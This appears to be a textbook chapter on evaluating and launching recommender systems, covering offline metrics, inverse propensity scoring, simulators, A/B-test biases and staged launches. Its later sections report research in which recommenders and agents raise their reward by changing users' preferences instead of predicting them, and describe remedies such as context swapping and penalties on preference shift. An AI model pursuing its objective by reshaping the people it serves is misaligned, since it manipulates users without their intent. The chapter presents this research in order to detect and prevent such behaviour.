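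1. **Choose the training window.** Train on windows of, say, 3, 7, 14 and 28 days, test each model on the next day, then move everything forward a day and repeat. Include several weekends and at least one shock, and measure the error on new and rarely shown videos separately. Choose the window with the lowest average error, unless it does badly on a group that matters.
2. **Choose the update interval.** Stop updating a model and compare it with a freshly trained one after an hour, six hours, a day and three days. Shorten the interval until the next reduction would gain less than it costs. Apply the same delay to labels as in the live system, so that the test includes any harm from incomplete responses.
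3. **Set alarms for prediction errors.** Compare average predicted and actual click rates for important groups of users and videos. An overall average isn't enough, since, as *On the Factory Floor* (2022) explains in its account of advertising models, predictions can be correct on average but wrong for individual examples. Use the same hour in previous weeks to estimate the normal range.
4. **Limit false alarms.** Checking 50 groups every hour means 1,200 checks a day. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations will cause about three false alarms a day. Requiring two breaches in a row would reduce this to about one every four months if the hours were independent. They won't be, so the team should test the rule on old logs. For very large errors, a single breach should be enough.
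5. **Watch the inputs too.** Changes in the mix of devices, countries or video categories are visible before people respond. Zhu and colleagues measured such changes with *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. An alarm here should prompt a check of the prediction errors, because many changes in the inputs are harmless.
6. **Match the response to the cause.** If the logs are faulty, stop training and restore a copy from before the fault. If a real event has changed what people watch, keep updating, but save a copy from before the event in case the model adapts too much. If the error has been rising slowly, retrain on recent data and check that the new model does better on the following day.

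## Deciding whether a recommender is ready to launch

A new model can do better than the old one on the next day's logs and still do worse with real viewers. Teams therefore run several tests before launch, starting with those that need only existing data.

| Test | Main cost | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Computing time | Bugs and clearly weaker predictions | Poor choices among videos the old system didn't show |
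| Value estimated from logs | Recording the old policy's probabilities | Large losses from a policy close to the old one | Failures of a very different policy |
| Simulated users | Building and checking the user model | Plans that fail even with simplified viewers | Errors in the user model |
| Small live experiment | Weeks of waiting and possible harm to viewers | Large, immediate losses | Small, rare or slow harms |
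| Staged launch | Exposing more and more viewers | Problems that appear only at scale | Harms that take longer than the launch |

Drawing on their work at Booking.com, Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini (2021) explain in *Simulations in Recommender Systems* that a company can run only a few live experiments at once but can test many candidates in parallel on logs and simulated users. The results of these offline tests therefore largely determine which candidates get a live experiment.

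### What held-out accuracy predicts

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts responses that engineers left out of its training data, preferably ones recorded after that data. If a new ranker's recall on those responses is half the old one's, something is probably broken, and there is little point in showing the new ranker's recommendations to viewers.

A good test score is hard to interpret, especially for a recommender that plans ahead. *Taming the Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Deffayet, 2024) found that most studies of recommenders trained by reinforcement learning test whether the model ranks the next item a person chose near the top of its list. This test covers only one step, and it counts the logged choice as the right answer even though the person could choose only from what the old system offered. A policy that would lead someone to a better topic therefore scores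 lower for doing so.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) compared the offline scores of 11 recommenders with their later performance in six simulated environments. Most of the environments had about 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In these, the researchers collected 100,000 ratings of randomly chosen items and tuned each recommender on them. Each recommender then served simulated users and retrained on their ratings until it had 200,000 ratings in total.

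Recommenders with better offline scores generally received higher ratings from the simulated users in all six environments. But beyond a certain point, a better offline score brought only a slightly higher average rating.

Some scores were also misleading. A neural recommender called AutoRec had a poor offline score and at first did barely better than random choice, but it quickly caught up with the best recommenders once it had trained on responses to its own recommendations. Results also depended on the amount of initial data. One method was among the best when it started with 100,000 ratings, but it ended up behind a simpler related method when it started with only 1,000.

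This is encouraging evidence for offline scores, but the initial ratings came from randomly chosen items, so they had no exposure bias. Offline scores based on a real platform's log would be less reliable.

Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, report an experiment on customers of the German online shop OTTO. They trained one network with an adjustable setting that makes it favour either items people will click on or items they will buy. They split users at random into five equal groups and gave each group a different setting. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2024 and covered about 26.5 million impressions.

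They compared the live results with two offline scores, Recall@20 for clicks and *order density*, which is the share of clicked items in the model's top 20 that people went on to order.

| Offline score | Live measure | Change in live measure per 1% rise in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click rate | +0.90% | 0.87% to 0.93% |
| Order density | Purchases per click | +1.26% | 0.33% to 2.19% |
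| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56% to 0.97% |
| Recall@20 | Purchases per click | −0.20% | −0.37% to −0.04% |

Recall@20 predicted clicks well, but a higher score was associated with slightly fewer purchases per click. A team that wants sales needs an offline metric that includes purchases.

All five groups used the same network, so the experiment shows that these scores can guide the choice of a setting, but not that they can compare two different designs. Spotify's two rankers had similar offline scores and clearly different live results. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the analysis treated millions of impressions as separate observations when there were only five settings and many impressions came from the same people.

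### Estimating a new policy's value from old logs

Accuracy doesn't tell a team how many clicks or minutes a new policy would earn. *Inverse propensity scoring*, or IPS, estimates this from the old policy's log. It uses the same weights as off-policy correction, but to evaluate a policy instead of training one:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ_k [π(a_k | s_k)/β(a_k | s_k)] × r_k

Here s_k, a_k and r_k are the user state, recommended item and reward in row k of the log. As before, π is the new policy's probability and β is the old one's.

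Suppose we use 1,000 logged recommendations from the ten-item example to judge the policy "always show item 10". The old policy showed item 10 once in every 55 recommendations, so only about 18 rows get a nonzero weight, 55 each. With exactly 18 such rows, the estimate is 18 × 55 × 10/1,000 = 9.9, close to the true value of 10.

But the number of rows with item 10 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about four. If the log has 14 of them, the estimate is 7.7, and if it has 22, the estimate is 12.1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 would remove this error, but only because item 10 always earns 10, whereas real responses vary. If people clicked on item 10 only 10% of the time, there would be a 15% chance of no clicks in the 18 impressions.

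The estimate is much more reliable when the new policy is close to the old one. Consider a policy that copies the old one most of the time and otherwise shows item 10:

| How often the policy departs from the old one to show item 10 | Effective sample size from 1,000 rows |
|---|---|
| 5% | 881 |
| 50% | 69 |
| 100% | 18 |

IPS is therefore reasonable for checking a small adjustment but poor for a redesign. It also needs *common support*, which means the old policy must have had some chance of making every recommendation the new one would make. Otherwise, the missing recommendations count as worthless in the estimate.

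Slates make the problem worse. Suppose the new policy would show three particular videos, and the old one had an independent 10% chance of putting each in its place. The old policy would then show the whole slate once in 1,000 visits, giving it a weight of 1,000. *Offline Evaluation of Ranking Policies with Click Models* (2018) avoids the need for exact matches by assuming a model of how people click. If a click depends only on the video and its position, each video can have its own weight of 10.

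Using a click model saves a lot of data, but the model may be wrong. Deffayet found in simulations that good scores on logged clicks didn't guarantee that a click model would stay accurate when the policy changed. Simpler models were generally more robust, even when the simulated users behaved in more complicated ways.

### Google's test of simulated newcomers

A simulator can evaluate a policy that logged data can't, provided its user model has counterfactual robustness, meaning that it still predicts user behavior accurately when the policy changes. One way to check this is to train the user model on an old policy's log, predict the effect of a new policy, and compare the prediction with what happens after launch.

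*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) did this for YouTube Music. The app asks new users to choose artists they like from a scrolling list, which changes as they choose. Live tests of this process are especially risky because each person normally goes through it only once. If an experimental policy offers someone a bad list, they may leave and not come back.

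The simulator has three parts:

1. A neural network generates a newcomer with a location, a device and a set of favourite artists. It learned from people who had completed the process and then used the service. The artists they played most in their first weeks served as an estimate of their tastes on arrival.
2. A second network goes through the list with this newcomer. For each artist, it predicts whether the person will select or skip the artist, and whether they will continue or stop.
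3. A simulation service connects these newcomers to YouTube Music's production system and stores their data separately, so that they don't affect what real people see.

The estimate of people's tastes is imperfect because the artists they selected also influenced what the app later recommended. Hsu and colleagues expected this influence to weaken as people searched and explored for themselves.

They trained the networks on logs from an older policy that used hand-designed rules. The new policy gave priority to artists that a model predicted the person would select. The table shows how selections and *impressions*, the number of artists people saw before stopping, changed compared with the old policy:

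| | Users | Change in selections (95% interval) | Change in impressions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11% to +2.83%) | −1.02% (−1.74% to −0.31%) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05% to +3.04%) | −1.25% (−3.57% to +1.07%) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03% to +2.36%) | −0.78% (−1.15% to −0.41%) |

The simulation's estimate for selections was close to the result after launch, while the live experiment's estimate had the opposite sign. The live experiment was still consistent with the result after launch, because its interval was wide enough to include +1.17% as well as a 5% loss. All three intervals for selections include zero, so we can't be sure that the new policy increased selections. The evidence for a small fall in impressions is stronger.

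The simulation's narrow interval can also give false confidence, because it covers chance variation among simulated newcomers but not mistakes in the user model. The launch figures compare periods before and after the change, so they measure its effect accurately only if people otherwise behaved the same.

Hsu and colleagues set two conditions for trusting this kind of prediction. First, the training data must be varied enough, either because several policies produced them or because people behaved in different ways. Second, the new policy must not differ radically from the policies that produced those data. They say this test met both conditions. The user model was trained on data from only one earlier policy, so most of the variety had to come from the users.

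### Using the simulator to choose a policy

The team then used the simulator to pick the best of three new versions of the selection model. The simulator predicted a 1.15% higher selection rate for the winner, with an interval from −1.71% to 4.01%. A live experiment found a gain of 2.06%, with an interval from 0.20% to 3.92%, and the team put the winner into production. This is a useful success, although the team did not test the other two versions live.

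A harder test was to rank several policies. Each policy scored an artist as the predicted chance of selection plus λ times a bonus for covering a new part of the range of music. The policy in production used λ = 0.1. The team simulated nine other values and chose three of them for a large live experiment. It also split the experiment's data into three periods and treated each as a separate small experiment.

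| Change compared with λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selections, simulation | +0.07% | +0.84% | +2.35% |
| Selections, large live experiment | −0.12% | +0.75% | +0.79% |
| Impressions, simulation | +0.75% | +0.47% | +0.50% |
| Impressions, large live experiment | −0.29% | −0.29% | +0.30% |

For selections, the simulation put the policies in the same order as the large experiment. The three small experiments gave three different orders, only one of which matched. But the live results for λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.2 differed by 0.04 percentage points, with margins of error above one point. Three policies also have only six possible orders, so a random guess would match one time in six.

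The simulation got the order wrong for impressions. It predicted the biggest rise for λ = 0.001, but in the large experiment impressions fell slightly with that value and rose only with λ = 0.2. (The order stated in the paper for the large experiment doesn't match these figures, but the simulation is wrong either way.) The margins of error were again larger than the differences, so neither ordering test is much evidence about the simulator. The prediction for the first new policy is better evidence, but it covers only one launch, and choosing artists on a phone for a few minutes is much simpler than using a video platform for months.

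Hsu and colleagues also point out that a live experiment will reveal when the simulator has overrated a policy, but if the simulator underrates a good policy, the team may discard it and never find out. They recommend occasionally running live experiments on policies that the simulator rates poorly.

### How much a small live experiment can show

A live experiment measures the response of real people, and random assignment means that the team doesn't need a model of how they behave. The main difficulty is chance. For an ordinary test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

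n = 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

independent recommendations, where p is the click rate and d is the change the team wants to detect. To detect a rise from 10% to 10.1%, n is about 1.4 million.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a new recommender is harmless. In the first YouTube Music test, the margin of error for selections was about four percentage points. Reducing it to one point would have taken about 16 times as many people, or more than two million.

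Even a precise result applies only to the conditions of the test. Bernardi and colleagues note that this is especially concerning for recommenders because the conditions keep changing. A two-week experiment during a football tournament may be a poor guide to how a recommender will perform in an ordinary fortnight.

An experiment can also end before an important effect appears. Suppose a new recommender immediately raises watch time by 2% among the people who stay, but each week it drives away an extra 0.5% of viewers. After two weeks, total watch time is still about 1% higher than it would have been, so a two-week test would favour the new recommender. But the gain is gone after four weeks, and after eight weeks watch time is 2% lower.

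A team can also reject a recommender too early. AutoRec started badly in the simulations but improved as it learned from its own recommendations, so a team that tested it only briefly would probably have rejected it.

### When both models learn from the same log

Another reason AutoRec might have done badly in an ordinary live experiment is that platforms often train the old and new models on a shared log. If the new model serves 5% of viewers, about 95% of its new training data come from the old model's recommendations. After a full launch, all of the new data would come from its own recommendations.

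The old model's results also change, because it learns from the new model's data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

In an experiment on a large recommender with millions of users, a new version boosted recently published content in a quarter of countries. People in the other countries kept the old version, but they also watched more of this content if their country's viewing habits overlapped with those of the countries that had the boost. This probably happened because the boost produced data on new items, which the old version then used. The evidence is only a correlation across countries, so other explanations are possible.

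The bias can make the worse recommender look better. In an invented example, a *greedy* recommender always shows the video it currently rates highest, while an exploring one sometimes tries others. Exploring lowers the click rate by 0.2 percentage points, but if every viewer gets the exploring recommender, the data it collects raise the click rate by 1 point. If half of viewers get it in a test, the data raise the click rate by half a point for both recommenders. The greedy recommender therefore scores 0.2 points higher in the test, even though launching the exploring one to everyone would produce a click rate 0.8 points higher than launching the greedy one.

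| Share of viewers with the greedy recommender | Greedy click rate | Exploring click rate | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10.8% | 10.80% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 10.72% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.40% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 10.08% |
| 100% | 10.0% | – | 10.00% |

The greedy recommender beats the exploring one by 0.2 points in every experiment because it benefits from exploration without losing clicks to it. But launching the greedy recommender to everyone would give a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 10.8% for the exploring one.

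Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, used a simplified mathematical model to work out when this reversal happens. Sharing data can make the worse algorithm look like the better one if its weakness is exploring too little. If its weakness is exploring too much, the experiment still shows correctly which algorithm is better.

They also propose a check that fits easily into a staged launch. The team gives the apparent winner more traffic and monitors the overall result. If that result gets worse, as it does in the table, the apparent winner is probably the wrong choice. On a real platform, the team would also have to allow for weekends, holidays and other changes over the same period.

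Sharing a log can also distort a test of which inputs a model needs. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a model that stops using one of its inputs. If the whole platform switches to this model and retrains it each day, performance drops for a day and then recovers, because the next day's log no longer reflects the removed input. In an A/B test with a shared log, the group that still uses the input keeps influencing the data, so the drop continues. The team could wrongly conclude that the model needs the input.

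### Keeping the two models' data apart

Brennan and colleagues compared three ways to reduce symbiosis bias:

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logs | Each model trains only on data from its own viewers | Each model has less data |
| Separate logs and items | Each group of viewers also gets its own part of the catalogue | Each model has less data and fewer items to recommend |
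| Clusters | People with similar habits, such as those in one country, all get the same model | Some overlap remains, and the estimates are less precise |

In a small simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, ordinary experiments sometimes exaggerated by nearly a factor of ten how often people chose a recommender's items. All three alternative designs reduced the error in the comparison. In the main set of tests, separating both logs and items helped most and clustering helped least, but clustering avoided the new error that comes from reducing the training data.

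With separate logs, a model trained on 5% of the data may lose to one trained on 95% just because it has less to learn from. The team can instead give 5% of viewers the new model and another 5% the old one, train each model only on its own group, and leave everyone else out of the comparison. Both models will be weaker than they would be after a full launch, but the comparison will be fairer. The team could also let both models use data from the other 90%, as YouTube did when it tested exploration, but they would then learn mostly from the old model's choices.

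### More precise experiments

Two papers from 2026 reduce the number of viewers an experiment needs by using the probability that each recommender would show a given video. If the old and new recommenders would both have shown a viewer the same video, the viewer's response doesn't help determine which recommender is better. An ordinary A/B test still includes that response, which adds noise.

Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, gives each recommendation a weight based on how much the policies disagree about it:

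w = (π_new − π_old)/(p × π_new + (1 − p) × π_old)

Here p is the share of traffic that gets the new policy. The estimated effect is the average of w times the response, after subtracting a baseline from the response to reduce noise.

Suppose both policies show the wheel video 80% of the time. The rest of the time, the new policy shows the chain video and the old one shows the mountain race. With an even split, the wheel video has a weight of 0, the chain video 2 and the race −2. If the click rates are similar, the variance falls by about 80%, so the team needs about a fifth as many recommendations for the same precision.

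In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) arrive at equivalent weights for an even split in a different way. They started from a surprising result in a simulated test of two fairly similar policies, where an ordinary A/B test picked the worse policy in 27% of trials, while IPS with a log from just one of the policies did so in 9%.

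IPS used the same log to estimate both values. If that log contained unusually keen viewers, both estimates were too high, and much of the error cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one estimate from the other. In an A/B test, the groups contain different people, so their errors are independent.

Konishi and colleagues reduced the number of samples an A/B test needs by comparing each policy with a hypothetical policy halfway between the two. They tested the method by applying artificial policies to user responses from KuaiRec's nearly complete table. To limit wrong choices to 5%, an ordinary A/B test needed 350 to 400 samples, while their method needed 100 to 200.

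Jeunen also found that an even traffic split isn't always best. In a simulated comparison of a cautious policy and one that explored a lot, giving the exploring policy 81% of traffic reduced the variance by 18% compared with an even split.

The results are promising, but neither paper reports a test on a live platform. The methods need the exact probability of every recommendation, which can be hard to calculate for a large model. When Jeunen simulated slates of 25 items, the basic version became less precise than an ordinary test once the policies differed a lot, but a version with a separate baseline for each position stayed more precise.

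These methods can also fail when one recommendation affects the response to the next. Suppose the new policy bores the cyclist with its first three videos, and both policies would then show the same fourth video. If the cyclist skips it out of boredom, the skip gets a weight of zero, and the method misses this harm from the new policy. It is safer to use these methods for immediate responses and an ordinary comparison of whole groups for viewing time or return visits. Neither method corrects for a shared log, so a more precise experiment could still lead to the wrong choice of policy.

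### A staged launch

In a staged launch, the team gives the new recommender to more viewers in steps and checks the results at each one. This can reveal overloaded servers and rare faults. If a fault affects one viewer in 100,000, a test on 100,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one affected. A stage with a million people would almost certainly include several cases, though the team still has to notice them.

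To measure slow effects, the team can keep a small group of users on the old recommender for several months after the launch. That group's model must keep training on new data, or it will become out of date and make the new recommender look better than it is. But if it trains on everyone's data, it will gradually learn from the new recommender's choices. The comparison is fairer if the team also sets aside a group of the same size on the new recommender, keeps a separate log for each group, and trains each group's model only on its own log.

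A launch plan could look like this:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the main measure, the smallest gain worth having and the largest acceptable loss. Set separate limits for new users and other important groups.
2. Test the model on later data and compare its errors by group. If a bug or a large loss shows up here, fix it before going further.
3. Estimate the policy's value from logs if the old system recorded its probabilities. Ignore the estimate if the effective sample size is too small to detect the largest acceptable loss.
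4. If there is a simulator, check whether it would have predicted the effects of earlier launches. Use it to choose candidates, and include an occasional one that it rates poorly.
5. Calculate how many viewers the live experiment needs, and run it for whole weeks. Use separate logs if the models differ in how much they explore or in which inputs they use.
6. Increase the new recommender's share in steps, such as 1%, 5%, 25% and 50%. Fix the dates for reviewing the results and use a test designed for repeated checks. Checking an ordinary 5% test ten times raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.
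7. Keep the old model ready to return. Continue to train it, save a copy from before the launch, and record which recommender produced each row of the log. If the launch goes badly, the team can then remove the new recommender's data from training.
8. Agree on the conditions for reversal in advance, and decide who can order one.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Errors, loading times or reports of unsuitable videos pass the agreed limit | Switch back automatically |
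| The whole confidence interval for the main measure is below the largest acceptable loss | Switch everyone back |
| The confidence interval still includes an unacceptable loss | Stay at the current stage and collect more data |
| One important group passes its own loss limit | Switch that group back and look for the cause |
| The overall result falls as the new recommender's share rises, even though it beats the old one at each stage | Return to the previous stage and repeat the experiment with separate logs |
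| After several weeks, people with the old recommender return clearly more often | Switch back, even if the new one increased viewing per visit |

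## Changes the recommender causes in its own data and users

A recommender can pass every test before launch and then become inaccurate because its recommendations change its users. Suppose a model correctly estimates that our cyclist clicks on 60% of cycling videos, so the platform shows more of them. The cyclist gets to know a few channels, starts following a race series, and some months later clicks on 64%, which makes the original estimate too low.

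Krueger and colleagues call shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour *auto-induced distributional shift*. Ordinary drift, such as growing excitement before a cup final, would happen with any recommender, and retraining can catch up with it. When the recommender causes the shift, the retrained model changes its users again.

### Why a stable model may not be the best one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and define the model's *performative risk* as

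PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Ordinary training minimizes loss over θ on fixed data. Here, changing θ also changes the data, so "best" can mean two things. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce.

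Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can recast as clicks. Half of the videos the cyclist sees are about cycling (X = 1) and half are about cookery (X = −1). The model has one parameter and predicts a click rate of 1/2 + θX. The true click rate is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the cyclist's original taste and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.3. Before the launch, the click rates are 60% and 40%, so the correct model has θ = 0.1. Once it is running, the rate for cycling videos rises to 63%. Retraining then sets θ to 0.13, which raises the rate to 63.9%. Further rounds take it to 64.3%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. The stable value is μ/(1 − ε).

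With squared error as the loss, the performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted rate for cycling | Actual rate once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before launch | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model has the lowest total error even though it is 7.5 percentage points off, because exaggerating the cyclist's taste pushes the click rates further from 50%. Clicks are easier to predict when the rates are closer to 0% or 100%. Minimizing prediction error may not be what the cyclist wants.

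In this example, each round of retraining removes 70% of the remaining distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges this steadily when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also gave conditions under which all stable and optimal models are close together. In other cases, stable and optimal models can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*.

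The theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. People have memories, so a second month of cycling videos may affect the cyclist differently from the first.

### A log that narrows while tastes stay the same

Recommendations can affect which videos the recommender gets data about, what users come to prefer and what creators make. These effects are hard to separate on a live platform, but a simulation can switch some of them off.

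Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item they hadn't chosen before. Users could already judge about 98% of an item's value to them, but they paid less attention to items further down the list.

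In one version, the recommenders trained once, halfway through a 100-step run. In the other, they first trained after ten steps, then retrained at every step on all the choices so far, including those their own recommendations had influenced.

To measure how alike users had become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender ranked as most similar. They calculated each pair's *Jaccard index*, the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. If the cyclist and a neighbour have each watched three videos and two are the same, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. Because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, the researchers compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that used everyone's true preferences.

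After a single round of training, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, all four realistic recommenders made users more similar than the ideal one did. This excess similarity kept growing, but users did not get correspondingly more out of their choices. The users who benefited least tended to be those who had converged most with their neighbours.

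Users' tastes did not change in this simulation, so feedback through the log must have caused the extra convergence. In a preliminary test, weighting reduced this convergence and made users better off, which fits the case for off-policy correction. But the simulated users could already judge items so well that they had little need of a recommender, so the simulation probably understates the benefits of a good one.

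### Tastes that feed on themselves

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates one user whose tastes change. The user sees five of 100 items at each step. An interest of 0 in an item gives a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 1 gives 73%. A click changes the user's interest in the item by an amount fixed for that item, and a skip changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

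Suppose each click on a repair video adds 0.01 to the cyclist's interest and each skip subtracts 0.01. An interest that starts at 1 rises by an average of 0.0046 each time the video appears, and one that starts at −1 falls by the same amount. Small initial differences therefore grow into extremes. For about half of the items in the simulation, a click lowered the interest instead, as it might for someone who has seen enough.

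Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps and found that the user's interests changed faster when the recommender had more information about the user. Interests changed most slowly with random recommendations. They changed faster with two algorithms that learned from clicks while exploring, and faster still with a recommender that had the user's exact interests. They changed fastest with a recommender that had information on which items would reinforce interest most, and this recommender also earned the most clicks in the long run.

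A little exploration, added as noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests, sped up the drift because it helped the recommender find items that strongly reinforced interest. More noise slowed the drift down. Adding enough new items to the catalogue stopped the drift for the random recommender and both exploring algorithms, but not for the two with perfect knowledge.

The runaway interests follow from the rule Jiang and colleagues chose. Their simulated user has no friends, job or other source of new interests, and items don't affect one another. The simulation is useful for comparing recommenders if tastes reinforce themselves, but it isn't evidence that real tastes work this way.

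### What creators make

Creators do not respond to their audiences in either simulation. They do in the RecSim NG demonstration, where a recommender that ignored creators lost the niche creators. Chaney and colleagues note that companies such as Amazon and Netflix already use data on their customers' behaviour to decide what to produce, so a recommender can change the collection it chooses from.

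An ordinary live experiment would miss most of these changes. Suppose a new recommender shows fewer repair tutorials to 5% of viewers. The tutorial makers lose only a small part of their audience and keep making videos. They may stop after a full launch, but by then no control group remains. If they stop during the experiment, both groups lose the tutorials, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the loss.

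### Changing users instead of predicting them

Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender built to predict clicks accurately. It can raise its accuracy score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, as the optimal model did with the cyclist. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, even if the designers wanted only the first.

Influence on users isn't always bad. A good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts, as intended. But a recommender may score better by changing users in ways nobody intended, and a seemingly harmless adjustment to its training may expose it to this incentive.

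They tested this with problems so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on the incentive if training revealed it. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current round but takes a whole point from the next. The agent is meant to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now for better conditions in the next round, much like a recommender that shows a weaker video now because it will make the viewer more predictable.

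With ordinary training, the agents behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With this added, the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacements. The reward was the same, but copies that had been cooperating were in better conditions when the copies were compared, so they were more likely to be kept.

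Even without population-based training, Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it too was supposed to value only the current reward. Its current choice usually matched its last one, so cooperating tended to coincide with good conditions.

One remedy, *context swapping*, moves the copies between separate environments so that each one's cooperation benefits another copy. It reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most of the simple tests, but the rate still reached 20% with ten copies and very frequent replacement.

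The researchers also built a toy news service. Showing an article on a topic always raised the reader's interest in that topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Some shift was therefore certain, and the experiment measured how much population-based training added. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was low. Context swapping didn't work well in this experiment.

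Live experiments can play a similar role to population-based training. Each version of a recommender serves its own group of viewers for weeks, so a version that makes them easier to please will look better at the end. The platform then keeps that version and builds the next one from it. At YouTube, Gemini models propose changes and live experiments select among them, which could speed up this cycle. We can't infer from the toy news service how strong the effect would be with real viewers, who are much harder to change.

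### Estimating preference change before launch

A recommender trained for long-term engagement, as SlateQ was, has a direct incentive to change its users if some tastes are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking for this before launch:

1. Assume a rule for how people choose from a slate according to their preferences. Use it to train a network on past slates and choices, so that the network estimates each person's preferences and how they change.
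2. Simulate people using the new policy and record how their preferences develop.
3. Simulate the same people with random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.
4. Judge the items people choose under the new policy in three ways: by their preferences at the time, by their original preferences and by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.
5. Train the policy to do well on all three.

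They tested the method on simulated users whose choices were less random in some parts of the range of preferences than in others. More predictable users were easier to engage, so a policy could gain by pushing people towards those parts. These are the engagement scores:

| Policy | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
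| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term policy had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that they would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but few platforms would consider it so.

For this table, the researchers used the true rules of the simulation, which a platform would have to estimate. When they trained with estimated preferences instead, the penalised policy still did far better overall, with its three scores adding up to 15.5, compared with 3.4 for the unpenalised policy. The estimated model ranked the two policies correctly, but it gave the unpenalised policy a total of 7.2, more than twice its true score, which made that policy look much less harmful than it was.

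Judging whether a change in preferences is good is harder than estimating the change. Suppose a beginner sees a good repair tutorial, discovers a love of mechanics and watches little else for a year. Another person gets the same stream of repair videos late at night and also watches little else, but wishes they could stop. Their preferences may look identical in the log. A penalty on preference change would count against both outcomes, although most people would welcome the first.

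Random recommendations aren't a neutral standard. They expose people to some subjects and not others, and in Jiang and colleagues' simulation they also changed the user's interests, though more slowly than other recommenders did. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and will penalise some harmless policies. They also say that we wouldn't want a recommender that acts to keep people's preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that removing a recommender's incentive to change people still lets them change in response to good arguments or evidence, whereas rewarding it for preserving their preferences might not.

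Their method is therefore better suited to flagging policies for people to examine than to deciding automatically which influence is acceptable.

### What bots found on YouTube

These simulations suggest that recommendations could make people's viewing narrower or more extreme. Most of the research on whether this happens on YouTube is about politics.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimated what people would watch if they only followed the recommendations. The study used the viewing histories of 125 real users, 93 of whom watched far-right content to varying degrees. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One then continued with what the real person had watched next. For another 60 videos, the second account chose the top video in the sidebar, the third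 a random sidebar video and the fourth a random homepage video.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The researchers found no consistent effect on how popular the videos were.

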